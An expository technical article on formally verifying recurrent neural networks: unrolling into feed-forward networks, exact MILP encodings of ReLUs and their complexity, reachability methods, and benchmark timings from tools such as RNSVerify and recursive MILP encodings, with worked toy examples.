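# Verifying recurrent neural networks: unrolling, invariants and the limits of completeness

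## Recurrent networks and the properties one may want to prove

A recurrent neural network processes a sequence, such as words, audio frames or sensor readings, one element at a time. It carries a vector, called the hidden state, from each step to the next, so the output at any step can depend on the whole sequence up to that point. A feed-forward network, by contrast, maps one vector of fixed size to another and keeps nothing between evaluations. Engineers have applied recurrent networks to speech recognition, machine translation and health data. Neural networks in general also serve as controllers, which choose an action in each state of a larger system.

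To verify a network is to prove that it has a stated property for every input in some set. The set is usually infinite, so no number of passed tests can prove the property. This matters in practice because small, carefully chosen changes to an input can make many recurrent networks misclassify it, as Jacoby, Barrett and Katz (2020) point out in *Verifying Recurrent Neural Networks using Invariant Inference*. When they wrote, almost all verification research dealt only with feed-forward networks.

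### Plain, LSTM and GRU cells

The plain recurrent layer computes

h_t = f(W h_{t-1} + U x_t + b)

Here x_t is the input at step t, W and U are weight matrices, b is a bias vector, and the activation function f acts on each coordinate separately. The initial state h_0 is a fixed vector, usually zero, and an output layer turns h_t into the output y_t. The recurrent cell, denoted F, is the function that maps the pair (h_{t-1}, x_t) to h_t. Traditional choices for f are the logistic sigmoid σ(v) = 1/(1 + e^{-v}) and the hyperbolic tangent, both smooth and bounded. Much of the verification literature instead uses the rectified linear unit, ReLU(v) = max(0, v), because it consists of two linear pieces.

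Plain layers are hard to train on long sequences. Chung, Gulcehre and colleagues (2014), in *Empirical Evaluation of Gated Recurrent Neural Networks on Sequence Modeling*, trace the difficulty to gradients that mostly vanish, and now and then explode, as they pass back through many steps. One remedy is to add gates, vectors of numbers between 0 and 1 that scale other vectors coordinate by coordinate. The best-known gated cell is the long short-term memory, or LSTM. Ko, Lyu and colleagues (2019), in *POPQORN*, a method for certifying recurrent classifiers, use it in this form, where ⊙ stands for coordinate-wise multiplication:

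- input gate: i_t = σ(W_i h_{t-1} + U_i x_t + b_i)
- forget gate: f_t = σ(W_f h_{t-1} + U_f x_t + b_f)
- output gate: o_t = σ(W_o h_{t-1} + U_o x_t + b_o)
- new content: g_t = tanh(W_g h_{t-1} + U_g x_t + b_g)
- memory cell: c_t = f_t ⊙ c_{t-1} + i_t ⊙ g_t
- hidden state: h_t = o_t ⊙ tanh(c_t)

The forget gate sets how much of the old memory is kept, the input gate how much new content is added, and the output gate how much of the memory is passed to the rest of the network. With f_t near 1 and i_t near 0, the memory hardly changes, so a feature from early in the sequence can persist for a long time. A plain layer can't do this because it overwrites its state at every step. In the version that Chung and colleagues tested, the gates also depend on the memory cell through diagonal weight matrices, so proofs do not carry over between this version and one without that dependence.

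The gated recurrent unit, or GRU, drops the separate memory cell. Cho, van Merriënboer and colleagues (2014), in *Learning Phrase Representations using RNN Encoder–Decoder for Statistical Machine Translation*, introduced it as a simpler relative of the LSTM. With the bias terms that *Formal Aspects of Language Modeling* (2023) includes, the gates and the candidate state are

- reset gate: r_t = σ(W_r h_{t-1} + U_r x_t + b_r)
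- update gate: z_t = σ(W_z h_{t-1} + U_z x_t + b_z)
- candidate: g_t = tanh(W_g (r_t ⊙ h_{t-1}) + U_g x_t + b_g)
- hidden state: h_t = (1 − z_t) ⊙ h_{t-1} + z_t ⊙ g_t

When the reset gate is near 0, the candidate depends almost entirely on the current input, as if the sequence had just begun. The update gate blends the old state with the candidate. The last equation follows Chung and colleagues, where z_t weights the candidate. Cho and colleagues let z_t weight the old state instead, so an update gate near 1 mostly replaces the old state in the first paper and mostly keeps it in the second.

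Chung and colleagues found in 2014 that both gated cells, the LSTM and the GRU, clearly outperformed tanh cells on raw speech, but they could not determine which of the two was better in general. Verification methods have since had to handle both.

Some bounds on gated cells follow directly from their equations. Every coordinate of an LSTM's h_t lies strictly between −1 and 1, because it is the product of a gate and a tanh. A GRU that starts at zero satisfies the same bound, since each new coordinate is a weighted average of the old one and a number between −1 and 1. But each step can add almost 1 to the LSTM's memory cell, so from c_0 = 0 these ranges alone give only |c_t| < t. The bounds on h_t hold at every step, but they are far too coarse to show that a classifier keeps its label.

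### The network as a transition system

Verification of ordinary programs starts from a transition system, which consists of a set of states, an initial state, and a relation that links each state to its possible successors. A recurrent network is also a transition system. Its state is the hidden state h (for an LSTM, the pair of h and c), its initial state is h_0, and the possible successors of h are the states F(h, x) for any input x in an allowed set X. Bollig (2026), in *Verification of Neural Networks*, describes a recurrent network as an automaton with infinitely many states.

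The current state and the input determine the next state, so the only uncertainty is in the inputs, and a proof must cover every possible sequence of them. Let R_0 = {h_0}, and let R_t be the set of all F(h, x) with h in R_{t-1} and x in X. Then R_t is the set of states possible after t steps, and the union of all the R_t is the reachable set. A property of the form "the network never enters a bad state" is true if and only if the reachable set contains no bad state.

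Two networks with a single hidden unit make this concrete. The accumulator, which Jacoby and colleagues use as their running example, is

h_t = ReLU(h_{t-1} + x_t)

and the leaky accumulator, which forgets half its state at each step, is

h_t = ReLU(0.5 h_{t-1} + x_t)

Both networks start at h_0 = 0, take inputs in [−3, 3], and output the hidden state. The table shows their hidden states over four steps, for a mixed input sequence and for the largest constant input.

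| Step | Mixed input | Accumulator | Leaky accumulator | Constant input | Accumulator | Leaky accumulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 2 | 1.75 | 3 | 6 | 4.5 |
| 3 | −1 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 9 | 5.25 |
| 4 | −3 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 12 | 5.625 |

In both networks a larger input never yields a smaller state, so the constant input 3 gives the largest state possible at each step. After t steps the accumulator can be anywhere in [0, 3t], and the leaky accumulator anywhere in [0, 6(1 − 0.5^t)]. The reachable set is therefore [0, ∞) for the accumulator and [0, 6) for the leaky accumulator.

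### Four kinds of property

**Local robustness** concerns a classifier and one recorded sequence x̄_1, …, x̄_T with label j. It requires that small changes leave the label alone:

for all x_1, …, x_T: if ‖x_t − x̄_t‖ ≤ ε for every t ≤ T, then y_{T,j} > y_{T,i} for every label i ≠ j

where y_{T,i} is the score of label i after the last step and ε is the permitted change per step. Ko and colleagues turn the question round and look for the largest ε that they can certify. They also treat the case in which only one element of the sequence may change, which suits text, where an attacker might replace a single word. For a worked case, let the accumulator assign the label "quiet" to a sequence when h_4 = 0, and take the mixed input of the table. Raising every input by ε raises the sum inside the last ReLU from −2 to −2 + 4ε. The label is robust up to ε = 0.5 and no further. Nothing follows about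 any other sequence.

An **output bound up to a horizon T** covers all allowed inputs at once:

for all x_1, …, x_T in X and all t ≤ T: y_t ≤ β

For the accumulator with T = 5, this holds with β = 15 because the state is at most the sum of the positive inputs so far.

The **unbounded output bound** removes the horizon:

for all t ≥ 1 and all x_1, …, x_t in X: y_t ≤ β

The change separates the two toy networks. The leaky accumulator satisfies the formula with β = 6, but the accumulator satisfies it for no β, even though it has the bound 3T for each particular T. A proof for T = 5, or for T = 5,000, is therefore no evidence that a single bound holds for all T.

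**Temporal properties** arise when the network controls something. Now the inputs are no longer free: they are observations of an environment, which in turn reacts to the network's outputs. With s_t for the environment's state, one turn of the loop is

x_t = O(s_{t-1}), h_t = F(h_{t-1}, x_t), y_t = A(h_t), s_t ∈ E(s_{t-1}, y_t)

where O yields the observation, A the action, and E the set of possible next environment states. The transition system then has pairs (s, h) as its states. Bollig gives a typical requirement: whenever a variable v reaches a critical threshold γ, it must soon fall below it again. With "soon" read as "within K steps", that is

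for all t: if v_t ≥ γ, then v_{t+k} < γ for some k between 1 and K

Closing the loop can change which properties are true. Suppose the environment always returns x_t = 3 − h_{t-1}. The accumulator, which is unbounded under free inputs, now computes ReLU(h_{t-1} + 3 − h_{t-1}) and stays at 3. The leaky accumulator computes ReLU(3 − 0.5 h_{t-1}), which gives 3, 1.5, 2.25, 1.875 and so on, alternating around 2 and halving its distance from 2 at each step. In this loop, the leaky accumulator therefore meets the requirement "whenever the state is at least 2, the next state is below 2". The accumulator is now bounded but violates the requirement, because its state stays at 3. With free inputs, the leaky accumulator would violate it too, since a run of 3s keeps its state at 3 or more.

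### The verification query and the exact encoding of a ReLU

Most tools check such formulas by searching for a violation rather than proving them directly. In the notation of Jacoby and colleagues, a verification query for a feed-forward network N is a triple ⟨P, N, Q⟩, where P is a condition on the input and Q is a condition on the output that expresses the *failure* of the property. An input x that satisfies both P(x) and Q(N(x)) is a counterexample. If none exists, the query is unsatisfiable and the property holds. In their small example, the network amounts to ReLU(x) + 2 ReLU(−x), and the property to check is that x ≤ 5 guarantees an output below 20. P is then x ≤ 5, and Q is that the output is at least 20. The input x = −10 is a counterexample because its output is 20.

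For a recurrent network, the query has a fourth component, the horizon T. With a horizon of five steps, the query for whether the accumulator can reach 16 is unsatisfiable, but the same query for 15 has a counterexample, five inputs of 3.

How does a solver decide such a query exactly? For ReLU networks the usual answer is a mixed-integer linear program, or MILP: linear constraints over real variables and some variables restricted to whole numbers. Let p be the input of a ReLU, with known bounds l ≤ p ≤ u where l < 0 < u, and let y be its output. *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (2017) uses one binary variable δ and the constraints

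y ≥ 0, y ≥ p, y ≤ uδ, y ≤ p − l(1 − δ), δ ∈ {0, 1}

If δ = 0, the third constraint and y ≥ 0 force y = 0, so y ≥ p requires p ≤ 0. If δ = 1, the fourth constraint and y ≥ p force y = p, so y ≥ 0 requires p ≥ 0. The constraints therefore admit exactly the graph of the ReLU. The name "big-M encoding" comes from the large constants that switch constraints on and off, here u and −l. The encoding remains a standard tool. For example, *Conformal Mixed-Integer Constraint Learning with Feasibility Guarantees* (2025) uses it to embed trained ReLU networks in optimisation problems.

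The size of the constants matters because a solver begins by letting δ take any value between 0 and 1, which makes the problem an ordinary linear program but admits some false solutions. In the accumulator's second step, p = h_1 + x_2 lies in [−3, 6]. At p = 0 the true output is 0, but the relaxed constraints are y ≤ 6δ and y ≤ 3(1 − δ), so δ = 1/3 allows y = 2. *A Unified View of Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (2017) compares this encoding with an older one that uses the larger of −l and u on both sides. Here that constant is 6, which allows y = 3 at p = 0. *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* proves that its version is as tight as linear constraints on p and y alone can be. This guarantee no longer holds when p is itself a weighted sum of other variables, as it is in any network of interest. The encoding needs only one binary variable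 and a few inequalities per neuron, but *When Deep Learning Meets Polyhedral Theory* (2023), a survey, warns that its relaxation is often poor, which makes the solver slow.

Branch-and-bound search removes the false solutions. The solver starts with the relaxed problem. If that has no solution, the query is unsatisfiable. If it has one, the solver runs the real network on the proposed input and stops if the violation is genuine. Otherwise it picks a ReLU whose δ is still undecided, creates one subproblem with δ = 0 and one with δ = 1, and treats each in the same way. For example, suppose the query is whether the accumulator's second state can be 1 or more when h_1 + x_2 = 0. The relaxation permits this because it allows y = 2. With δ = 0 the output must be 0, and with δ = 1 it must equal p, which is also 0, so neither subproblem has a solution. The procedure always ends, because m ReLUs have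 at most 2^m combinations of settings and each full combination leaves a plain linear program. Good bounds can prune most of these combinations, but this is not guaranteed.

A method that is fast on every query is unlikely to be found, because the query is NP-complete when P and Q are conjunctions of linear constraints. A violation has a short certificate that a computer can check quickly, but no known algorithm finds one in polynomial time in every case. The certificate can be the setting of each ReLU, which leaves a linear program to solve. Guessing the violating input itself does not suffice without a bound on the length of its representation, as *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (2021) points out. *Reachability In Simple Neural Networks* (2022) supplies a polynomial bound that an earlier proof lacked, and extends membership in NP to all piecewise linear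 activation functions.

The hardness half of the proof encodes 3SAT, a standard NP-complete problem, in a network. The task in 3SAT is to make a list of clauses true at once, each of the form "A or B or C". For inputs that are 0 or 1, the expression 1 − ReLU(1 − r_1 − r_2 − r_3) equals 1 if at least one r is 1, and 0 otherwise. For a negated variable, 1 − r replaces r. The network sums these expressions over all k clauses, and its output is k exactly when every clause is true. To force each input to be 0 or 1, the encoding also requires ReLU(r − 0.5) + ReLU(0.5 − r) − 0.5 to be zero, which holds only at those two values. The 2021 paper shows that verification remains hard for networks with just one layer and for very simple specifications. These are worst-case results, so a particular network may still be easy to verify.

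All of this depends on the activation functions being piecewise linear. Sigmoid and tanh have no exact linear encoding, and the theory for them is less settled. Bollig describes a specification logic for networks that is decidable for ReLU. If the networks may also use sigmoid, tanh and a logarithmic variant of ReLU, deciding the logic becomes equivalent to deciding the theory of the real numbers with exponentiation, a problem that Tarski posed and nobody has solved. LSTM and GRU cells use both sigmoid and tanh, and also multiply their outputs.

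### Sound and complete

A verification method is *sound* if it never declares a false property proved. It is *complete*, for a stated class of problems, if it always ends with either a proof or a true counterexample. For ReLU networks of fixed size and linear conditions, branch-and-bound with the exact encoding is both sound and complete, given exact arithmetic and unlimited time. A method that only computes outer bounds, such as an interval for each neuron, is sound but not complete, because when its interval overlaps the forbidden region, the network may violate the property or the interval may be too wide. Testing finds only real violations, but it cannot prove that a property holds for an infinite set of inputs.

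It is often reasonable to give up completeness and verify a simpler object that allows every behaviour of the original network and perhaps some more. If the simpler object has no violation, neither does the network. If it has one, the violation may be spurious, and the user has to refine the approximation or accept the answer "unknown". A complete method can also take too long to be useful, since completeness puts no limit on running time.

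### What recurrence adds

For a fixed horizon, one can turn a recurrent network into a feed-forward network by copying the cell once per step, so in principle the exact encoding covers ReLU recurrent networks too. However, the resulting network can be very large. A hundred hidden units over a hundred steps make 10,000 ReLUs, and the worst-case verification time is exponential in that number. Real tasks do reach such lengths. Jacoby and colleagues mention sequences of hundreds of steps in speaker recognition.

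The copies also all use the same weights, unlike the layers of an ordinary deep network. In a feed-forward network, one layer may magnify a disturbance and the next may shrink it, but a recurrent cell that magnifies a disturbance once can keep magnifying it. Approximation errors can grow in the same way, because the bounds computed for one step are the starting point for the next. If each step adds an error of at most 0.1 and multiplies the error it inherits by at most ρ, the total for the leaky accumulator, where ρ is 0.5, stays below 0.2 however long the sequence is. After 100 steps, the total may reach 10 for the accumulator, where ρ is 1, and nearly 13,800 if ρ is 1.1, which makes the bound useless. Reusing the weights also has an advantage, because an argument about one application of the cell can hold for all of them. Inductive invariants rely on this.

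Unrolling fails when the number of steps has no limit, because no finite network agrees with the recurrent one on sequences of every length. Bollig proves that no algorithm can decide, for every recurrent network with a ReLU hidden layer and a sigmoid output, whether some input string of any length scores at least one half. No method can therefore be both sound and complete for that class of networks and that property.

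## Unrolling a fixed number of steps into a feed-forward network

For a fixed horizon T, unrolling is exact. Akintunde, Kevorchian and colleagues proved this for ReLU networks in *Verification of RNN-Based Neural Agent-Environment Systems* (2019). They used the result to build RNSVerify, a verifier for agents that act in an environment and keep a memory of their observations. They knew of no earlier method for verifying recurrent networks. A year later, Jacoby and colleagues still described unrolling as the only general approach available, though they went on to replace it with invariants.

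### The equivalence theorem and its two constructions

Take a plain recurrent layer with n hidden units and m numbers per input, and let its output be y_T = ReLU(V h_T), where V is the output matrix. The theorem states that for every T ≥ 1 there is a feed-forward network N_T with

N_T(x_1, …, x_T) = y_T for all x_1, …, x_T

N_T receives the whole sequence as one long vector and has one layer per step, followed by an output layer. The one difficulty is that each layer receives only the output of the layer before it, so earlier layers must pass later inputs along. For example, the first two layers must pass x_3 to the third.

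Akintunde and colleagues give two ways to do this. In "input on start", the first layer multiplies every input by U, and later layers carry each product forward to the layer that uses it. In "input on demand", the layers carry the raw inputs, and each layer multiplies by U only the input that it uses. For T = 3, the weight matrices are as follows, where I is an identity block, 0 is a zero block and a semicolon separates block rows.

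| Layer | Input on start | Values after the layer | Input on demand | Values after the layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | [U 0 0; 0 U 0; 0 0 U] | h_1, Ux_2, Ux_3 | [U 0 0; 0 I 0; 0 0 I] | h_1, x_2, x_3 |
| 2 | [W I 0; 0 0 I] | h_2, Ux_3 | [W U 0; 0 0 I] | h_2, x_3 |
| 3 | [W I] | h_3 | [W U] | h_3 |
| 4 | V | y_3 | V | y_3 |

Layers 1 to 3 also add the bias b to their first block and apply the ReLU to that block alone. (The paper has no bias term, and the block sizes in its general formulas are off by one, so the matrices above do not match them entry for entry.)

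Induction on t shows that after layer t, the first block equals h_t and the remaining blocks hold inputs t + 1 to T, either unchanged or multiplied by U, depending on the construction. For t = 1, the first layer computes ReLU(U x_1 + b), which equals h_1 because h_0 = 0. If the claim holds for t, layer t + 1 computes ReLU(W h_t + U x_{t+1} + b) in its first block, which is h_{t+1} by definition, and copies the remaining inputs. After layer T only h_T is left, and the output layer maps it to y_T. If the initial state is not zero, adding W h_0 to the first layer's bias makes the base case hold.

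The carried blocks bypass the ReLU because applying it to them could change the result. In the leaky accumulator, W is 0.5 and U is 1, so the two constructions coincide. On the inputs 0.5, 1.5, −1, the layers produce (0.5, 1.5, −1), then (1.75, −1), then ReLU(0.875 − 1) = 0, which is the correct third state. A ReLU on every coordinate would have turned the carried −1 into 0 and given 0.875. Akintunde and colleagues say that the inputs travel "unchanged", although their definition of a feed-forward network puts a ReLU on every hidden node. If a tool requires a ReLU on every hidden node, one can add a constant to each carried value that is large enough to keep it non-negative, and subtract the constant where the value is used.

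### What a feedback loop adds to the size

An unrolled network of length T contains nT ReLUs in its hidden layers. Jacoby and colleagues count (T − 1)n new nodes, which agrees, since the original network already has n. For a classifier that reads a recorded sequence, these extra nodes are the only burden that unrolling adds.

An agent, however, acts at every step, and its next observation depends on its action. RNSVerify checks two kinds of property for this loop. The first is "after k steps, C holds", where C is a linear constraint on the environment's state or a disjunction of such constraints. The second is "C_2 holds within k steps, and C_1 holds until then". To check the first kind, RNSVerify encodes the initial states, k turns of the loop and the negation of C as constraints, then uses a MILP solver to search for a violating run. For the second kind, it proceeds step by step, keeping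 only the runs on which C_2 has not yet held. The property is true if no runs remain, and false if a remaining run violates C_1 or if any run remains after step k. Akintunde and colleagues prove that the procedure returns "true" exactly when the property holds, provided that linear constraints describe the environment and its initial states.

In this procedure, the action at step t depends on the whole history of observations, so at step t RNSVerify adds a new unrolling of length t to the constraints. With three steps, the query contains h_1 three times, h_2 twice and h_3 once. With T steps, it contains 1 + 2 + … + T = T(T + 1)/2 copies of the cell, and therefore nT(T + 1)/2 ReLUs if the cell has n units. For 16 units and 8 steps, that is 576 ReLUs, compared with 128 in a single unrolling.

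The number of times waiting inputs are copied grows faster still. An unrolling of length t copies inputs from one layer to the next t(t − 1)/2 times. Over all lengths up to the horizon T, the total is T(T² − 1)/6, which grows as the cube of T and is 84 for T = 8. If each input has two numbers, as in the experiment below, input on demand carries 168 numbers in all. Input on start carries 1,344, because it has already turned each waiting input into a vector of 16 numbers.

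### Activation patterns

The size of the query is thus polynomial in the horizon, but the time to solve it may not be. *Probabilistic Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks for Single and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes unrolling as effective but exponential in the horizon, which is correct for the worst case of the search. The nT ReLUs allow up to 2^(nT) activation patterns, or choices of which ReLUs are active, which is about 3.4 × 10^38 for 16 units and 8 steps. The 576 binary variables of the feedback query allow 2^576 settings. Since all copies of h_1 must agree, at most 2^128 of these settings can occur in real runs (ignoring ties where a ReLU's input is exactly zero), but the relaxed problems inside branch-and-bound do not enforce this agreement until the solver has fixed enough of the variables.

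Avoiding the unrolled network altogether doesn't help in the worst case. *Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks with Star Reachability* (Tran, Choi and colleagues, 2023) computes the exact set of hidden states step by step, representing it as a union of "star sets". Each star set consists of a centre plus combinations of basis vectors whose coefficients satisfy linear constraints. A ReLU whose input can have either sign cuts a star in two, so one step can multiply the number of stars by 2^n. The paper proves a worst-case bound of 2^(nT + p) stars after T steps, where p is the number of output units. It nevertheless reports that the exact method ran ten times faster than RNSVerify.

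Speed of this kind is possible because most patterns usually cannot occur. A ReLU whose input has a known sign is a linear function, and it needs neither a binary variable nor a split. Consider again the accumulator as a classifier that outputs "quiet" when h_4 = 0, on the sequence 0.5, 1.5, −1, −3, and let every input vary by up to 0.2. Interval arithmetic gives these ranges for the inputs of the four ReLUs:

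[0.3, 0.7], [1.6, 2.4], [0.4, 1.6], [−2.8, −1.2]

The first three ReLUs are always active and the last is always inactive, so only one of the 16 patterns remains and the label is proved without search. If the inputs vary by up to 0.4, the third range becomes [−0.2, 2.2] and its ReLU is undecided. The fourth range, [−3.4, −0.4], is still negative, so two patterns remain. If the inputs can take any value in [−3, 3], the range at step t is [−3, 3t] and no ReLU is ever decided. How much bounds help depends on how much the inputs can vary under the property and how quickly the bounds widen from step to step.

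Recent exact methods use binary variables where they matter most. Zhang and Xu (2026), in *Forward and Backward Reachability Analysis of Closed-loop Recurrent Neural Networks*, represent reachable sets as hybrid zonotopes, which are linear images of continuous variables in [−1, 1] and binary ones, tied together by linear equations. Only an undecided ReLU introduces binary variables. If the user limits their number, the method ranks the undecided ReLUs by the area of the triangle that would relax them, and relaxes some of them to stay within the limit. Without the limit, the sets are exact. In a feedback loop the next input is a function of the earlier states, so Zhang and Xu also keep the constraints that link them. Tran and colleagues do not need these constraints because they work with a recorded sequence, where the perturbation at step t is independent of the hidden state, and can simply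 add the two sets. *Robustness Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks with Abstraction Refinement* (2026) ranks undecided hidden units by an attribution score called SHAP and refines the influential ones first.

### The pendulum experiment of 2019

Akintunde and colleagues tested RNSVerify on a standard control task in which an agent keeps a pendulum upright. They trained a recurrent network with 16 ReLU units. At each step it took the angle θ and the angular velocity as input, and its two outputs determined whether the push was −1 or 1. The pendulum started between upright and π/64 to the right, with a velocity between 0 and 0.3 in the same direction. The property to verify was that θ > −ε after T steps, meaning that the pendulum had not fallen more than ε to the left. The table gives the number of variables in the query and the solver Gurobi's running time in seconds on a laptop processor,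 for the widest and narrowest of four tolerances.

| Steps | Variables, on start | Variables, on demand | ε = π/10, on start | ε = π/10, on demand | ε = π/70, on start | ε = π/70, on demand |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 273 | 273 | 0.056 | 0.004 | 0.014 | 0.014 |
| 2 | 736 | 620 | 0.052 | 0.060 | 0.197 | 0.253 |
| 3 | 1,455 | 1,055 | 0.372 | 0.247 | 0.552 | 0.125 |
| 4 | 2,494 | 1,590 | 2.578 | 2.176 | 0.368 | 0.198 |
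| 5 | 3,917 | 2,237 | 20.57 | 10.04 | 0.663 | 0.294 |
| 6 | 5,788 | 3,008 | 73.97 | 13.99 | 23.99 | 0.359 |
| 7 | 8,171 | 3,915 | 54.30 | 31.93 | 207.8 | 0.478 |
| 8 | 11,130 | 4,970 | 693.2 | 0.689 | 243.3 | 0.703 |

The variable counts in both columns fit cubic polynomials exactly, as expected from the number of waiting inputs. If the pattern continued, 20 steps would need about 115,000 variables with input on start and 33,500 with input on demand.

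Input on demand was faster in 25 of the 32 combinations of four tolerances and eight horizons, equal in two and slightly slower in five, although Akintunde and colleagues write that it was faster in all cases. The five slower cases were all at two or three steps. From four steps on it was always faster, and at eight steps with ε = π/10 it was faster by a factor of a thousand.

That factor needs some care, because the time depends on the answer as well as on the size. To prove a property, the solver has to rule out every branch of its search, but it can stop as soon as it finds a violation. For ε = π/70 and three steps, the property is false. With input on demand, RNSVerify took an eighth of a second to return a run that starts upright and at rest and ends at θ = −0.046, just beyond the threshold of −0.045, with the agent pushing left throughout. For ε = π/10, the time drops from 31.93 seconds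 at seven steps to 0.689 at eight, most likely because the pendulum is still within the tolerance at step 7 and beyond it at step 8. If so, the times for proofs rise from 0.004 to 31.93 seconds in seven steps, which is weak evidence for the paper's statement that the tool scales well with the number of steps. A false property can also take a long time to refute. With input on start, the solver took more than 200 seconds at seven and eight steps for ε = π/70, although the pendulum had very probably fallen too far already.

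Because the motion of a pendulum involves a sine, Akintunde and colleagues approximated it with a trained ReLU network. A "true" result is an exact proof about that network, but it carries over to the pendulum itself only if the approximation error is bounded.

### Encoding each hidden state once

A MILP encoding can avoid the repeated histories because a constraint about step 3 can refer directly to the variables for h_2 and x_3, without passing anything through layers. Hosseini and Lomuscio (2023), in *Bounded and Unbounded Verification of RNN-Based Agents in Non-deterministic Environments*, used this to build a recursive encoding, which also covers networks with several recurrent layers. Hosseini, Lomuscio and Paoletti (2025), in *LTL Verification of Memoryful Neural Agents*, extended it to several agents and to nested temporal formulas, and combined it with bound propagation. For each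 step t, the procedure keeps the constraints from step t − 1 and adds those for one more turn of the feedback loop, which link h_t and the environment's state s_t to h_{t-1} and s_{t-1}. The query has one copy of the cell per step, with nT ReLUs in total for a single layer, and the number of variables grows linearly with the horizon. This is still unrolling in a sense, but it encodes each hidden state only once and doesn't have to carry inputs forward until they are needed.

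Every bounded temporal formula is equivalent to a combination, by "and", "or" and "not", of statements of the form "after i steps, cᵀs ≤ d". Hosseini and colleagues use this to show that bounded verification is decidable for all systems that piecewise linear constraints can describe. The combination is a condition on each individual run. For example, every run of the accumulator satisfies "h_1 ≤ 1 or h_1 ≥ 1", although neither half is true of all runs. The solver must therefore look for a single run that violates both halves, rather than verify each half separately.

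Before calling the solver, the method runs a check that takes less computation, which Hosseini and colleagues call bound propagation through time. It encloses the initial environment states and hidden states in a box, with a lower limit ℓ_i and an upper limit u_i for each coordinate. It then computes a box that contains every state reachable in one step, and repeats this up to the step in question. If the last box satisfies the constraint, the property is proved; otherwise the result is "unknown".

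The final test has to be done with the right corner of the box. The constraint cᵀs ≤ d holds on the whole box if and only if

Σ_i max(c_i ℓ_i, c_i u_i) ≤ d

That is, one takes u_i where c_i is positive and ℓ_i where it is negative. The published pseudocode tests only the two corners ℓ and u, which is unsound when c has entries of both signs. For example, with the box [0, 1]² and the constraint s_1 − s_2 ≤ 0.5, both corners give 0, so the test passes, but the point (1, 0) gives 1. The error would not affect a constraint on a single coordinate, such as a limit on an angle, because one of the two corners always attains the maximum in that case.

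The third ingredient, adaptive splitting, uses the boxes to simplify the MILP. Even when the boxes cannot settle the property, they show that the inputs to many ReLUs are never negative or never positive. The method replaces each such ReLU with its input or with zero, respectively, before building the MILP, so the solver has fewer binary variables to branch on.

Hosseini and colleagues illustrate all this with a small network that has two inputs in [0, 1] at each step, two feed-forward units and one recurrent unit:

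- a = ReLU(−x_1 + x_2)
- b = ReLU(x_1 + x_2)
- z_t = ReLU(a − b + z_{t-1}), with z_0 = 0

Here x_1 and x_2 are the coordinates of the current input. The property is z_t ≤ 2. Interval arithmetic gives a ∈ [0, 1] and b ∈ [0, 2], so a − b is at most 1 and the upper bound on z_t rises by 1 per step. The bound is 2 at t = 2, which proves the property there, but 3 at t = 3, which leaves it undecided.

The bound is loose because it combines a = 1 with b = 0, which no input can produce. Only the input (0, 1) gives a = 1, and it also gives b = 1. An exact encoding keeps this connection. Since x_1 + x_2 is never negative, adaptive splitting first replaces b by x_1 + x_2, which removes three of the nine ReLUs in the query for t = 3. If x_2 ≥ x_1, then a − b = −2x_1. Otherwise a = 0 and a − b = −x_1 − x_2. Both are at most 0, so z_t stays at 0 and the property holds for t = 3 by a wide margin. A compromise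 is to replace the constant bound on a with a linear one. The bound a ≤ (x_2 − x_1 + 1)/2 implies a − b ≤ 0.5, which proves the property for t = 3 and t = 4 but not for t = 5.

### Timings for bounded properties since 2025

To compare the encodings, Hosseini and colleagues trained a network with two recurrent layers of 32 units to land a simulated spacecraft in unpredictable wind. They asked whether the craft's angle stays within ±ε of zero after t steps, and stopped each attempt after 10,000 seconds. These are the times in seconds for ε = π/30, on a 16-core workstation:

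| Steps | RNSVerify | Recursive MILP | Recursive MILP with bounds and adaptive splitting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23.1 | 5.8 | under 0.1 |
| 3 | 413.8 | 25.6 | 0.2 |
| 4 | 1,728.7 | 49.1 | 33.3 |
| 5 | 8,648.9 | 77.7 | 50.4 |
| 6 | timeout | 92.9 | 73.1 |
| 8 | timeout | 335.9 | 193.4 |
| 10 | timeout | 1,392.0 | 396.2 |

Most of the speedup comes from encoding each hidden state once. At five steps, the recursive encoding is about a hundred times faster than RNSVerify, which does not finish from six steps on. The boxes alone are enough for the first three steps, where verification is almost instant, but after that they only help the solver. Hosseini and colleagues claim to be about ten times faster than the plain recursive encoding at larger horizons, but they report a factor of only 3.5 to 4 at ten steps, depending on ε.

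Verification time still grows with the horizon, though more slowly than before. Between five and ten steps, it rises eightfold for the best method and eighteenfold for the plain recursive encoding. In a second experiment, two or four agents with two recurrent layers of 8 units each had to reach landmarks, and verification time grew almost exponentially with the number of steps, up to nine. These horizons are short, since a controller that acts ten times a second completes ten steps in one second. For properties without any horizon, the same paper uses other techniques, including inductive invariants.

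The chain of per-step constraints also appears in work on controllers without memory. *Closing the Loop* (2026) unrolls a system with such a controller into one graph, where each step contains the controller, the dynamics of the environment and a disturbance. It encloses each nonlinear term between bounds, whereas the pendulum experiment fixed a piecewise linear approximation of the dynamics in advance. The same branch-and-bound search can tighten an enclosure or split a ReLU. The enclosures always contain the true dynamics, which removes the gap between the approximate environment and the true one.

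### Why an LSTM has no exact MILP form

The induction at the start of this section does not depend on the ReLU. If each layer computes a full LSTM step and passes on both the hidden state and the memory cell, the unrolled network agrees with the LSTM on every sequence of length T. But at each step, every LSTM unit adds three sigmoids, two tanhs and three products, for a total of eight nonlinear operations, compared with one for a plain ReLU unit. A GRU unit adds two sigmoids, one tanh and three products, or two products if its last equation is written as h_{t-1} + z_t ⊙ (g_t − h_{t-1}).

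None of these operations has an exact MILP encoding. A MILP describes one polyhedron for each setting of its integer variables, so with bounded integers it can describe only a finite union of polyhedra. The graph of a ReLU is a union of two line segments, but the graph of a sigmoid is curved, and no finite number of segments matches it exactly. Training the network with piecewise linear gates would still leave the products. A product of a binary variable and a bounded real one has an exact linear encoding, but a gate can take any value between 0 and 1, and the surface uv is curved.

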